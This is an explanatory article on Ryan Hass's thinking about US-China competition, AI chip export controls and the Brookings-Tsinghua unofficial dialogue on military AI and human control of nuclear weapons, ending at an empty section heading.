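# Ryan Hass on US-China relations and official talks about AI

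## Hass's career and his theory of competition with China

Ryan Hass is an American foreign policy scholar and former diplomat. He directs the John L. Thornton China Center at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and since 2019 he has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts about artificial intelligence (AI) in national security. He thinks the United States can compete hard with China while keeping channels open with Beijing to reduce the dangers of AI. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded during a United Nations conference, he said that the two governments must agree on an agenda before talks begin, and that progress will be uneven and depend on where both see themselves as vulnerable.

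Hass spent 15 years in the Foreign Service. According to his curriculum vitae, Brookings' *Ryan Hass* (2025), he worked on Taiwan policy from 2005 to 2007, trained in Mandarin, and worked in the political section of the US embassy in Beijing from 2009 to 2012. From 2013 to 2017 he was director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia on the National Security Council staff, which coordinates foreign policy across the government from the White House. According to his official biography, Brookings' *Ryan Hass*, he traveled with President Obama on the 2014 state visit to Beijing and joined the American delegation for Chinese leader Xi Jinping's 2015 visit to Washington. R. David Edelman, an MIT technology policy researcher who served in government in the same period, credited Hass in the Geneva podcast with in effect running the 2015 visit. Hass joined Brookings in 2017 and has led its China Center since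 July 2023. He also advises two consulting firms, McLarty Associates and the Scowcroft Group.

Hass's work uses several diplomatic terms. Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means talks between experts and former officials, which bind neither government. Edelman argues that Track II talks let people try out ideas while governments keep full deniability. A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a notification or a shared rule, that lowers the chance of one side misreading the other. Hass and the China technology scholar Graham Webster use "strategic stability" to mean a state of mutual vulnerability between the United States and China. This is separate from "constructive strategic stability," a slogan that Xi proposed and President Trump accepted in May 2026.

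### Competitive interdependence

Hass published *Stronger: Adapting America's China Strategy in an Age of Competitive Interdependence* with Yale University Press in March 2021, just after an older policy had collapsed. For 25 years after the Cold War, American governments of both parties had engaged China and hedged against it, hoping to draw it into an American-led order. *After the Responsible Stakeholder, What?* (2019) traces how that hope unraveled as China became more repressive at home and more assertive abroad. Hass did not want to revive the old policy. He credited the first Trump administration with seeing that something had changed under Xi, but faulted its tariffs for raising prices in the United States without changing Beijing's behavior.

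His alternative starts from competitive interdependence, the condition of two countries that compete intensely but depend on each other too much to separate without harming themselves. Law & Liberty's mostly favorable review, *Can America Tame the Dragon?*, reduces the idea to two axioms. The first is that competition is the "defining attribute of the relationship," because Beijing means to weaken and eventually end American alliances in Asia and no accommodation will pacify it. The second is that the two countries cannot disentangle themselves, because they are the largest players in a world economy far more integrated than it was during the Cold War.

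Hass told an interviewer for the Asia Experts Forum that the concept is a framing device, not a cure-all. It is useful for sorting problems. He sees no compromise on Taiwan that would satisfy both sides, so the task there is to avoid war. On other matters the two countries gain or lose together: they trade more than $600 billion a year, their economies tend to move in the same direction, and neither can escape the other's epidemics or emissions. At the book's launch in 2021, the CNN correspondent Kylie Atwood noted that Hass had listed AI among the subjects for sustained talks with Beijing, along with COVID relief, climate change and health care.

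Hass rejects separation from China as a policy because it would be costly and would not solve the problems the two countries share. He had also raised a security risk in an earlier policy brief, *Principles for Managing U.S.-China Competition* (2018). If Beijing decides that Washington is set on hostility, he wrote, it will have less reason for restraint. He noted that China had not long before fought wars with its neighbors, exported its ideology and been a leading proliferator. Nor does he expect the United States to turn China into the country Americans wish it were. He told the Asia Experts Forum that a diplomat learns to work by increments and that total victory comes only at the end of terrible wars.

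Hass argues that the United States should prioritize stopping any power from dominating Asia, keeping sea and air routes open, protecting the credibility of its promises to allies, and defending a rules-based trading system. Outside those areas, he would encourage China to carry more of the burden of global problems.

### Why American strength comes first

The practical advice in *Stronger* (Hass, 2021) concerns the United States more than China. Hass argues that Washington will do better in the competition by improving conditions at home than by trying to impede Chinese initiatives. The host of the Sinica Podcast's *Ryan Hass on his new book, ‘Stronger’* described this as running faster instead of tripping the other runner.

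Hass's reasoning is partly psychological. At the launch, recorded in Brookings' *Stronger* (2021), he described "10-foot-tall syndrome," an idea he traces to James Schlesinger, a Cold War secretary of defense, who thought Americans treated Soviet officials as giants and themselves as mere mortals. Hass fears the same mistake about China. When American officials tour the world warning of Chinese influence, he argues, they end up reacting to every Chinese move. Allies then begin to wonder whether Washington knows something bad about its own prospects, and they may hedge.

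Hass also lists China's weaknesses and America's advantages. China borders 14 countries, four of them nuclear-armed, and has territorial disputes with five. It imports food and fuel over sea lanes that its navy could not yet protect. Its debt had doubled in a decade and its population was aging. The American economy was then $7 trillion larger. The United States had allies around the world, while China had, by his count, only North Korea, "with an asterisk." Hass called the book a bet that the United States would recover from its latest fear of decline, as he thinks it did from earlier ones.

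Law & Liberty's reviewer accepted most of this but had two reservations. The first was about what "slow down" means. The United States may be unable to make China give up its economic model, but it can act against the theft of American companies' intellectual property and limit the reach of firms such as Huawei. The reviewer suspected that Hass underrated the scale of these practices. Hass acknowledges the need to deal with them, so the two differ on how much weight to give such measures, and the same disagreement is sharper over chip controls. The reviewer also doubted that Americans still believed in their own principles firmly enough to outshine anyone with them.

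Events since 2021 have cast doubt on parts of Hass's assessment. He had listed energy dependence among China's weaknesses, but in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) he reports that reserves, renewable power and varied suppliers kept China's growth intact through the energy shock of that year's Iran war. He adds that Beijing had already made Trump retreat in the 2025 trade war. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Hass said on a Brookings podcast that the United States could no longer claim to hold the initiative and set the agenda.

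The interdependence half of the theory has held up better. Hass borrows a test from Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser. A country has "escalation dominance" in an economic fight if it supplies something the other side needs and cannot quickly replace, and can also neutralize or absorb the retaliation. China can withhold rare earths and the magnets made from them, and the United States can withhold technology, but neither passes the test because retaliation can badly hurt both.

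### Channels for a rivalry that will last

Hass argues that if competition is permanent and neither side can impose its will, the two governments need ways to keep a quarrel from growing into a war. According to the 2018 brief, if neither side sees any benefit in starting a conflict, the danger lies in accidents and misreadings, made worse by leaders who hate to look weak and who escalate when they might have bargained. The brief's remedy is to close off paths to escalation one at a time.

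Earlier administrations had already set up hotlines, rules for close encounters between ships and aircraft, advance notice of space launches, and procedures for handling cyber incidents in real time. Hass proposed considering whether outer space and autonomous weapons needed similar measures. He also wanted to restore a "no surprises" practice of privately telling the other government before announcing a decision that affects it, since keeping quiet brings no real tactical gain and raises the risk of misreading. He did not intend these measures to stifle competition. He wrote that within agreed bounds, each side could complain more frankly, because a complaint would be less likely to make the whole relationship hostile.

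Hass acknowledges that a single agreement can do little. He wrote that talks on government-backed hacking for commercial gain changed behavior on that narrow problem, but did not settle how to distinguish ordinary espionage from theft for profit when the target was, for example, a defense contractor.

At the launch, Atwood asked Hass the hawks' question of why the United States should work with China on subjects like AI when it could work with Japan and South Korea. Hass replied that he had seen diplomacy with Beijing produce results on Ebola, Iran and North Korea, and had seen China return an American underwater drone it had seized. He also thought that a visible effort to work with China would make allies more comfortable siding with Washington, because they would not feel they were joining an anti-China bloc. He said that if the effort failed, "the world will know where the obstruction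 is."

The second argument holds even when talks produce nothing, which makes it useful to an advocate and hard to test. Hass himself gave a major counterexample to the first. He told the Asia Experts Forum that many analysts had believed a mortal threat to humanity would push the two countries to cooperate. When COVID came, the two countries fell back on habits of confrontation instead. A shared danger from AI may therefore not be enough to bring the governments together, even if both recognize it.

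### The objection that calm favors Beijing

Talks can do harm, because a government that wants next month's meeting to go well has a reason to put off this month's sanctions, and a rival that needs time to catch up gains from every delay. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, who had chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made a version of this argument in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "No Substitute for Victory." They wanted the United States to win the competition instead of managing it, and they accused the Biden administration of putting process ahead of results and bilateral calm ahead of wider security.

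Jonathan Czin, a former CIA officer who works at Hass's center and co-hosts his podcast, raised a similar worry in Brookings' *What does China want from a Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He argued that Beijing mostly wanted time, because it expected its leverage to grow. The summit of May 14 and 15 gave Czin something more specific to criticize. In its official account, China announced a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability" to guide ties "over the next three years and beyond," wording that Hong (2026) highlights in *Xi-Trump summit*. The White House adopted the phrase but added "fairness and reciprocity." Liu (2026) observes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that Washington promoted the deals it had made at the summit, while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

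Czin called the phrase a trap and gave his reasons in Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026). He argued that it signals to Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei that Washington puts stability with China ahead of its partners. It also gives Beijing grounds to object to measures that Americans regard as self-defense, such as export controls and arms sales to Taiwan. When Washington takes such measures anyway, Beijing can tell third countries that the Americans broke the agreement. Patricia Kim, another colleague, was less critical. She thought stability was worth working toward and that the difficulty lay in what each side expects of the other, since Xi had tied the phrase to American respect for his red lines on Taiwan.

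Hass, the host, asked Czin why Washington could not accept the phrase and define it to suit itself. Czin acknowledged that it could, then gave his objections, which Hass did not rebut. In his September 2026 essay, Hass concedes a good deal to the critics. He calls the phrase a breakthrough for Xi, who had sought American agreement to such formulas since 2012 without success, and writes that Beijing is trying to gain time.

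Hass comes closest to answering Pottinger and Gallagher in the same essay, though he does not address them there. He writes that both countries are buying time. The United States is trying to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths, while China works on airplanes and advanced semiconductors. Whether the calm favors Beijing then depends on which country uses it better, so the argument returns to the book's first priority, rebuilding American strength. This answer is fair but limited, since the calm would still favor Beijing if Washington wasted the time. In the April podcast, Hass himself hoped that the Iran war would end soon so that the United States could get back to rebuilding its strength.

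Hass's own account gives mixed evidence on how far the calm has constrained the United States. The administration restricted imports of Chinese drones and robots, threatened sanctions over Iran and organized partners to reduce their reliance on Chinese supplies. It also loosened technology restrictions, and Trump said he would consult Xi about arms sales to Taiwan, which is close to what Czin feared. But the softening began well before the slogan. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* recounts that Trump raised tariffs on China to as much as 140 percent in 2025, then changed course after China retaliated. That October, he paused further economic pressure in return for rare earths. Dialogue about military or technological risk can hardly have caused the softening, since Hass complained in April 2026 that only the economic channel had been active before the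 summit. China's control of critical supplies is a better explanation.

On summits, though, the critics have the stronger argument. In 2018 Hass thought summits gave Washington leverage, because Chinese leaders cared about their image and would trade substance for ceremony. By May 2026, in Czin's reading, Beijing was offering Trump ceremony in return for substance, and the promise of a September visit by Xi would discourage competitive moves in the months before it. Kim pointed out that Trump had seemed willing to hold back an arms package for Taiwan at Xi's request.

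Their case is weaker against the narrow channels Hass recommends. Washington can agree to a hotline or a rule for close encounters at sea without accepting a doctrine about the whole relationship, and Czin himself wanted the two governments to discuss their differences instead of setting them aside. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’)* makes a similar distinction in its title, accepting coexistence with China but rejecting the doctrine.

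Trump and Xi nonetheless reaffirmed the phrase in September 2026, at the White House summit that also launched an official dialogue on AI. Michael Swaine, a guest on *From Zero-Sum Competition to Constructive Strategic Stability* (Swaine and Anderson, 2026), welcomes the change and argues that stability would serve American interests better than zero-sum competition. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* includes a forecast of a "snapback" to much tougher rivalry, because the two countries' interests diverge too widely for the calm to last. Hass does not expect the calm to last either. He notes that most of the American national security establishment favors a harder line than Trump's, and that the president who takes office in January 2029 may be less willing to heed Beijing's concerns.

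## The AI race and chip export controls

Hass argues that both countries are buying time. If so, their progress in technology is a good way to judge how well each is using it. His Brookings essay on three pathways for the relationship lists signs to watch for in China. Two concern AI: whether China learns to make advanced chips at scale, and whether its AI companies keep making breakthroughs with limited computing power. He has mostly asked colleagues about the AI race itself rather than giving his own answers.

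### Who leads, and whether "race" is the right word

In April 2024, Hass and Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the United States had "a notable lead" over China in AI for national security. The claim covers military and security uses rather than AI models in general, and they gave no measure of the lead. They argued that both countries were moving fast enough to make talks urgent.

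He returned to the subject in June 2026 as host of Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast with Edelman and Kyle Chan, the technology specialist at Hass's center. Hass gave no verdict of his own, but said the Trump administration often spoke of a race to explain its push for more energy production and lighter regulation of AI companies. Chan called the word an oversimplification. Edelman agreed, and thought American officials used it largely to justify policies after the fact, while the idea was more deeply rooted in China. When Hass asked whether people were using the framing as a tool, Edelman said both sides were.

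Chan objected mainly that the two countries want different things. American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do any mental task a person can. He cited estimates that they would spend a trillion dollars or more on data centers and computing in 2027. Chinese officials want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Edelman thought power would come from spreading AI in this way. Chinese firms contribute to this spread with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He said some American companies use these models despite their misgivings because they cost about 5 percent as much as American ones.

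When Hass asked which country was better placed to lead, Edelman bet on the United States for invention, citing its talent and capital, but said that China was adding electricity supply faster. Chan expected American companies to lead in software and Chinese companies in robots and self-driving vehicles. China has the parts suppliers and the factories where robots can work and collect data for the next generation. Hass ended the episode with "a renewed sense of optimism" that the United States could use AI to improve its own condition, which is the standard he set in *Stronger*.

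Still, the word "race" is hard to avoid. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, published in July, Chan (2026) introduced the Chinese model Kimi K3 by calling the contest between the United States and China arguably a bigger AI race than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic. The word also affects how Beijing reads American policy. In his September essay, Hass noted that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." He thought Chinese leaders might give that plan more weight than Trump's friendly remarks about Xi.

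### How a chip control works and where it fails

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working together, and the American company Nvidia designs the best ones. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration barred Nvidia, its rival AMD and other American designers from selling their high-end AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls the move a landmark in relations between the two countries. The reasoning is that with fewer chips, Chinese laboratories have less computing power, so they must train smaller models, take longer to train large ones and run fewer experiments.

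Hass asked Chan on the June podcast whether the controls were working. Chan said they were working in the near term, because they made it harder for Chinese laboratories to train models at American scale. He was less sure about the longer term.

One weakness of the export controls is smuggling. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary carried by ChinaTechNews, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December 2026 that the company had broken no trade laws. Senators wanted to know how many chips had reached China and how they got there. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines what the hearing left unanswered.

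A Chinese company can also get around the controls without importing anything, by renting time on chips in a third country's data center. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses a rule against this that the Commerce Department issued on November 16. Another way around the controls is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and so gets some of the benefit of computing power that someone else paid for. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, by Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi, reports that three major American developers say they have suffered distillation attacks.

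Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Chan described China's attempt to reproduce at home an industry now spread across the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He doubted that any single chip from Huawei, China's leading designer, would match Nvidia's. But Chinese firms are linking more chips together and writing more efficient models. They are also looking for ways to make chips without the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Netherlands can supply. Chan thought the resulting chips might be good enough to run models, even if not to train the largest ones. Edelman wondered whether American restrictions had strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing and so helped create the rival industry that Washington feared, though he said "we may never know."

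The target of a control can also retaliate, and in 2025 China did.

### The Busan truce

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons, and China dominates their processing. In autumn 2025, the Commerce Department expanded its trade blacklist, which would have put thousands more companies with Chinese connections under American export controls. Beijing responded on October 9 by extending its own controls on rare earths. According to an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), China modeled the new rule on American chip controls. Foreign companies would have needed Beijing's approval to export any product in which Chinese material made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value.

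Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to a one-year truce. Washington suspended the blacklist expansion and lowered some tariffs, and Beijing suspended the October 9 rule. UTS points out that the Chinese rule had not yet taken effect, and that the licensing system already restricting rare earths remained in force. The United States also kept its main chip controls, but only for a short time.

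In a set of commentaries Brookings published after the meeting, Hass called the result "a shallow truce with limited deliverables." The two governments had given accounts that did not match. The White House said China would in effect eliminate its current and proposed controls on rare earths, while China promised much less in its version. Three earlier truces that year, reached in Geneva, London and Madrid, had soon broken down. "Announcing deals is easy," Hass wrote, but negotiating an agreed text with firm commitments is difficult.

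He was still cautious in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. Hvylya's *Brookings expert reveals why Trump's trade truce with Xi hangs by a thread* reports that he called the truce "no more than a gentleman's handshake," which an incident in the Taiwan Strait or another spy balloon could undo. But he also said it might last because both leaders had accepted that their countries depended on each other economically. According to his pathways essay, that dependence extends beyond rare earths and chips, since the United States also needs Chinese batteries and drug ingredients, and China needs American software, aircraft engines and ethane.

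Events have supported that explanation more than the warning. In September 2026, Hass reported that the truce was holding, although American officials complained that China was "only partly meeting its obligations" on rare earths. Busan is therefore good evidence for competitive interdependence, at least over one year. But Czin, writing in the same set of commentaries, thought the deal set "a pernicious precedent" because Washington had traded away export controls that it had previously refused to negotiate over. Hass later described the same change without condemning it, writing in the pathways essay that the administration now used chip controls as possible "deal sweeteners" to win concessions on trade.

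### Hass on the H20 and H200 sales

Trump had begun loosening the chip controls before Busan. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* describes the terms. In July 2025 he let Nvidia sell China the H20, one of its weaker AI chips, if the US government received 15 percent of the revenue. In December he approved sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25 percent share. A rule issued in January 2026 capped the exports at half of what American customers buy. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that this cap would allow about 890,000 chips.

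Hass describes these decisions without saying whether he would have made them. He writes in the September essay that Trump "watered down" policies meant to slow China's technological advance, and he counts the chip sales among the things Beijing had long hoped for from an American president. His description is hardly approving, but he does not call for reversing the sales or say which chips he would restrict. His recent essays mention Biden's October 2022 controls only in general terms, so it is hard to tell from them whether his view has changed.

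His broader theory does not settle the matter either. In *Stronger*, Hass favors improving America's own position over holding China back, which suggests he would not rely heavily on controls. He has also advised keeping export controls off the agenda of AI talks, which would leave Washington free to decide on them separately. In the pathways essay, he judges the rivalry by which country reduces its dependence on the other faster. By that measure, chip controls have a serious drawback because they push China toward making its own chips. But they also slow Chinese AI in the meantime, and Hass does not say which effect he thinks is larger. Chan comes closer to an answer. He would keep an American lead in a few narrow areas, such as AI for hacking and cyber defense, and he warns against separating the two countries' AI industries too crudely.

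### The arguments for tighter and looser controls

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping the controls. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he says that the H200 is the most powerful AI chip Washington has ever cleared for China, and argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. If he is right, each chip sold gives China computing power that it could not easily get elsewhere. IAPS, a research institute that studies AI policy, likewise concluded that H200 exports could seriously boost China's most advanced AI. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) want legislators to close the remaining loopholes. They argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

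Huang argues the opposite. According to Williams and Badgi, he says controls shut American firms out of a huge market and speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, adds that sales take money from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research and keep leading Chinese AI firms reliant on American technology. ITIF therefore opposed the 25 percent fee, which makes American chips less competitive. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* makes the related argument that American companies should be allowed to sell China very capable chips, but not their best ones, to discourage the growth of AI systems built entirely on Huawei hardware.

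Later events posed problems for both sides' arguments. The administration cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that none had bought any by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. By September, according to Hass, Beijing had quietly let several large technology firms buy limited quantities. Sales cannot keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia if their government will not let them buy, and Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress in AI to support its own chip industry. But the large influx of legal chips that IAPS expected had not arrived either. The smuggling allegations support McGuire on one point, since buyers would have little reason to take the risk if Huawei's chips were as good.

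The gap between the two countries' best models is small. Williams and Badgi put the American lead in May 2026 at "mere months." A few weeks later, Edelman said it was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asked. Supporters of controls can argue that China would have caught up without them, and opponents can argue that more than three years of restrictions achieved very little, but neither can show what would have happened otherwise. A CNBC report gives the first view some support, saying that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with limits on distillation, could widen the gap through 2027. Tao (2026) cites the report in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

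*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) is similar in spirit to *Stronger*. Wessner thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and he would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

How much it matters to delay a rival depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), put recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, at the center of the argument over controls. If such self-improvement occurs, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking, and even a brief delay would matter a great deal. Hass's scoring suits a slower contest, in which both countries have years to build mines, refineries and chip factories. Goujon and Reynolds think Washington will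 probably settle between making deals over the controls and enforcing them strictly. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said in late November that the administration would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

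## The unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua and human control of nuclear weapons

Both countries' armed forces will use AI whatever Washington decides about chips. Hass's longest-running practical work on the subject concerns how to keep those uses from starting a war. He does this work in the Track II talks that Brookings has held since October 2019 with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing.

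Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks while he worked at Brookings, explained the reasons for them at a public Brookings event, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). By 2018 people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had shown how quickly the technology was advancing. Meserole worried that two governments building military AI without talking would misread each other and end up in a conflict neither wanted. The organizers began with only two countries because Meserole believed that useful nuclear norms had formed between the superpowers first and then spread. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled that Brookings approached Tsinghua in July 2019, after a session on AI at a forum the university hosted.

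### Who takes part and how the talks work

Two philanthropic organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the dialogue. Kahl has led the American team in recent years. Its members have included Edelman, Meserole and Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

The Chinese team is closer to the state. Tsinghua CISS's interim report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), lists 17 members. Most are academics, but two are retired senior colonels who worked at the National Defense University, and another holds a senior post at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research body. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified."

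Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that the teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The teams meet in third countries and met online during the pandemic. Hass and Kahl describe the venues as neutral, although at least two rounds took place in Munich, and Germany is an American ally.

The teams published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thought this eased the pressure, and that dinners and side conversations built relationships strong enough to survive the move online. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, gives another reason for meeting privately and abroad. Experts fear that joining such talks could cause political or regulatory trouble for them or their employers, or make later travel harder.

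Early on, each side wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful were about how AI systems fail. If American officers believe their Chinese counterparts do not understand these failures and will field unsafe systems anyway, they have an excuse to cut corners on safety themselves, and the same is true in reverse. Exchanging memos weakens that excuse, at least among the people who read them.

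The first scenarios Schneider added were short hypotheticals that already included the use of AI alongside nuclear weapons, a subject she had not been sure the group was ready for. Later, the Americans and Chinese played full games on the same side, about an AI error that leads to escalation in a conventional war. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country's system had failed. The two teams also took turns proposing scenarios, and she learned something about each side's fears from the ones it chose.

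Ideas from these meetings reach the two governments informally, and officials on either side can take them up or disown them. Hass and Kahl wrote in their April 2024 essay for Brookings that the teams worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. Xiao described a similar purpose in January 2025. She said that if governments were not ready to discuss the subject, scholars should go ahead and prepare, according to *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), a report in the state-run *China Daily*.

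### Shared understandings and a glossary in two versions

Hass and Kahl reported in April 2024 that the teams had agreed on three substantive points. First, weapons using AI should comply with international law, especially the principles of distinction (attackers must tell soldiers from civilians) and proportionality (the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain). Second, these weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Third, humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and bear responsibility for it.

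"Appropriate" can mean very different things to two militaries, which is one reason the teams also began a glossary. By February 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the American side 42. In Munich in February 2024 the teams discussed the first six:

- weapons systems
- unmanned systems
- autonomy and automation
- autonomous weapons systems
- lethality
- human-machine interaction

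Each team writes its own glossary, drawing on its government's publications where it can, and the two teams then compare their glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) warns that none of its definitions is official. The American entry for weapons distinguishes lethal from non-lethal ones, while the Chinese entry, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), distinguishes offensive from defensive ones.

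A merged definition would be tidier but less useful, because compromise wording that neither military uses would not tell an American officer what the drafters of a Chinese military document meant by a word. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who works on the glossary, said at the January 2025 event that the aim was to learn why the two sides define things differently. For "meaningful human control," she said, the teams compared the technical traditions and security cultures behind each definition. The Chinese team also had a precedent in the joint glossary of nuclear terms that, as Xiao pointed out, the five recognized nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks.

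Even within the United States, people use "strategic stability" differently. Hass and Webster use it to mean mutual vulnerability, while the American glossary defines it as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to attack first. Two countries can be vulnerable to each other and still have reasons to strike early in a crisis.

The American team published its glossary in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The March terms came from the twelfth round. At that round, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American additions include "loss of control," meaning that humans can no longer direct or oversee an AI system.

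At the January 2025 event, Hass, who moderated, said his Chinese colleagues had seemed more skeptical about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, said current methods would not produce it, while Xiao said experts in China argued fiercely over the question. Schneider thought leaders' beliefs were the practical issue, because a government that thinks its AI is generally intelligent may let it make larger decisions. When a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed, Schneider said nobody in the dialogue could speak for either military. She added that Washington had published its policies on military AI, but the group was still waiting for comparable documents from Beijing.

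In early 2026 members of both teams published essays on terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposed that the two countries adopt common safety guidelines for AI models, so that criminals could not pick the country with the weaker rules. He also wanted them to share information about people who try to misuse the models. Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings defense scholar, agreed but doubted that this would be enough, since computers and biological laboratories are much harder to monitor than missile sites. Qi Haotian of Peking University favored small, separate steps that could build trust through practice. The teams did not adopt these individual arguments as joint positions.

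### The nuclear rule, from early win to presidential statement

Hass first made the public case for the nuclear rule with Webster, in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. They wrote it after Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 to open official AI talks. Hass and Webster thought it impossible to persuade either military to give up AI, so they wanted the two governments to set boundaries on its use. They recommended "tangible early wins" to show both governments that the talks were worthwhile. Their example was a common understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons and that no one should ever automate the decision.

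The agreement on human control of nuclear weapons took about a year. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), Biden's national security adviser, explains that it was hard to reach because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and because Beijing would have to separate itself from Moscow, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain what had changed and replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

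In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed" the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ..." China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same wording in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), except that the presidents "stressed" the need. The state news agency Xinhua made the reference to AI explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), writing that the presidents wanted human control "instead of AI."

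The accounts differed more on other military uses. The Americans reported that both leaders wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner." China's main readout left out both this and the need to address the risks of AI systems. Both points appeared a few hours later in a spokesperson's fuller version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). Beijing therefore accepted the broader language but gave it less prominence than the nuclear rule.

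### Whether the dialogue helped

Kahl told the January 2025 audience that the goal of keeping humans in control of nuclear launches had emerged in the dialogue, and that the team was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the work, seemed to credit the glossary. Hass claimed no credit for Lima. He closed the event by saying that experts from the two countries could discuss "very difficult things," including a war between them, "in a way that allows us to hear each other."

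It is well documented that the teams had reached their understanding by April 2024 and that the presidents endorsed a very similar principle seven months later. It is an inference that the understanding contributed to the endorsement, and there are other explanations. Before the Woodside summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said the White House already wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command with China, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Experts outside the dialogue also recommended the idea, including CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute. And in October 2024 Biden put a similar rule into a national security memorandum, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

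The American half of the statement can thus be explained without Track II. It is harder to explain why Beijing agreed to say this in public. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China, US launch AI dialogue*, credits the official meeting held in Geneva in May 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare that meeting, which would make its influence on Lima indirect. It is also plausible that retired colonels and state researchers who had discussed the principle with Americans for years assured Chinese officials that it was not a trap, but this is a guess, since Beijing has not explained its decisions. Sullivan attributes the statement to negotiation between the governments. He calls Track II talks valuable in the same essay, but does not connect them with Lima.

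### What human control leaves out

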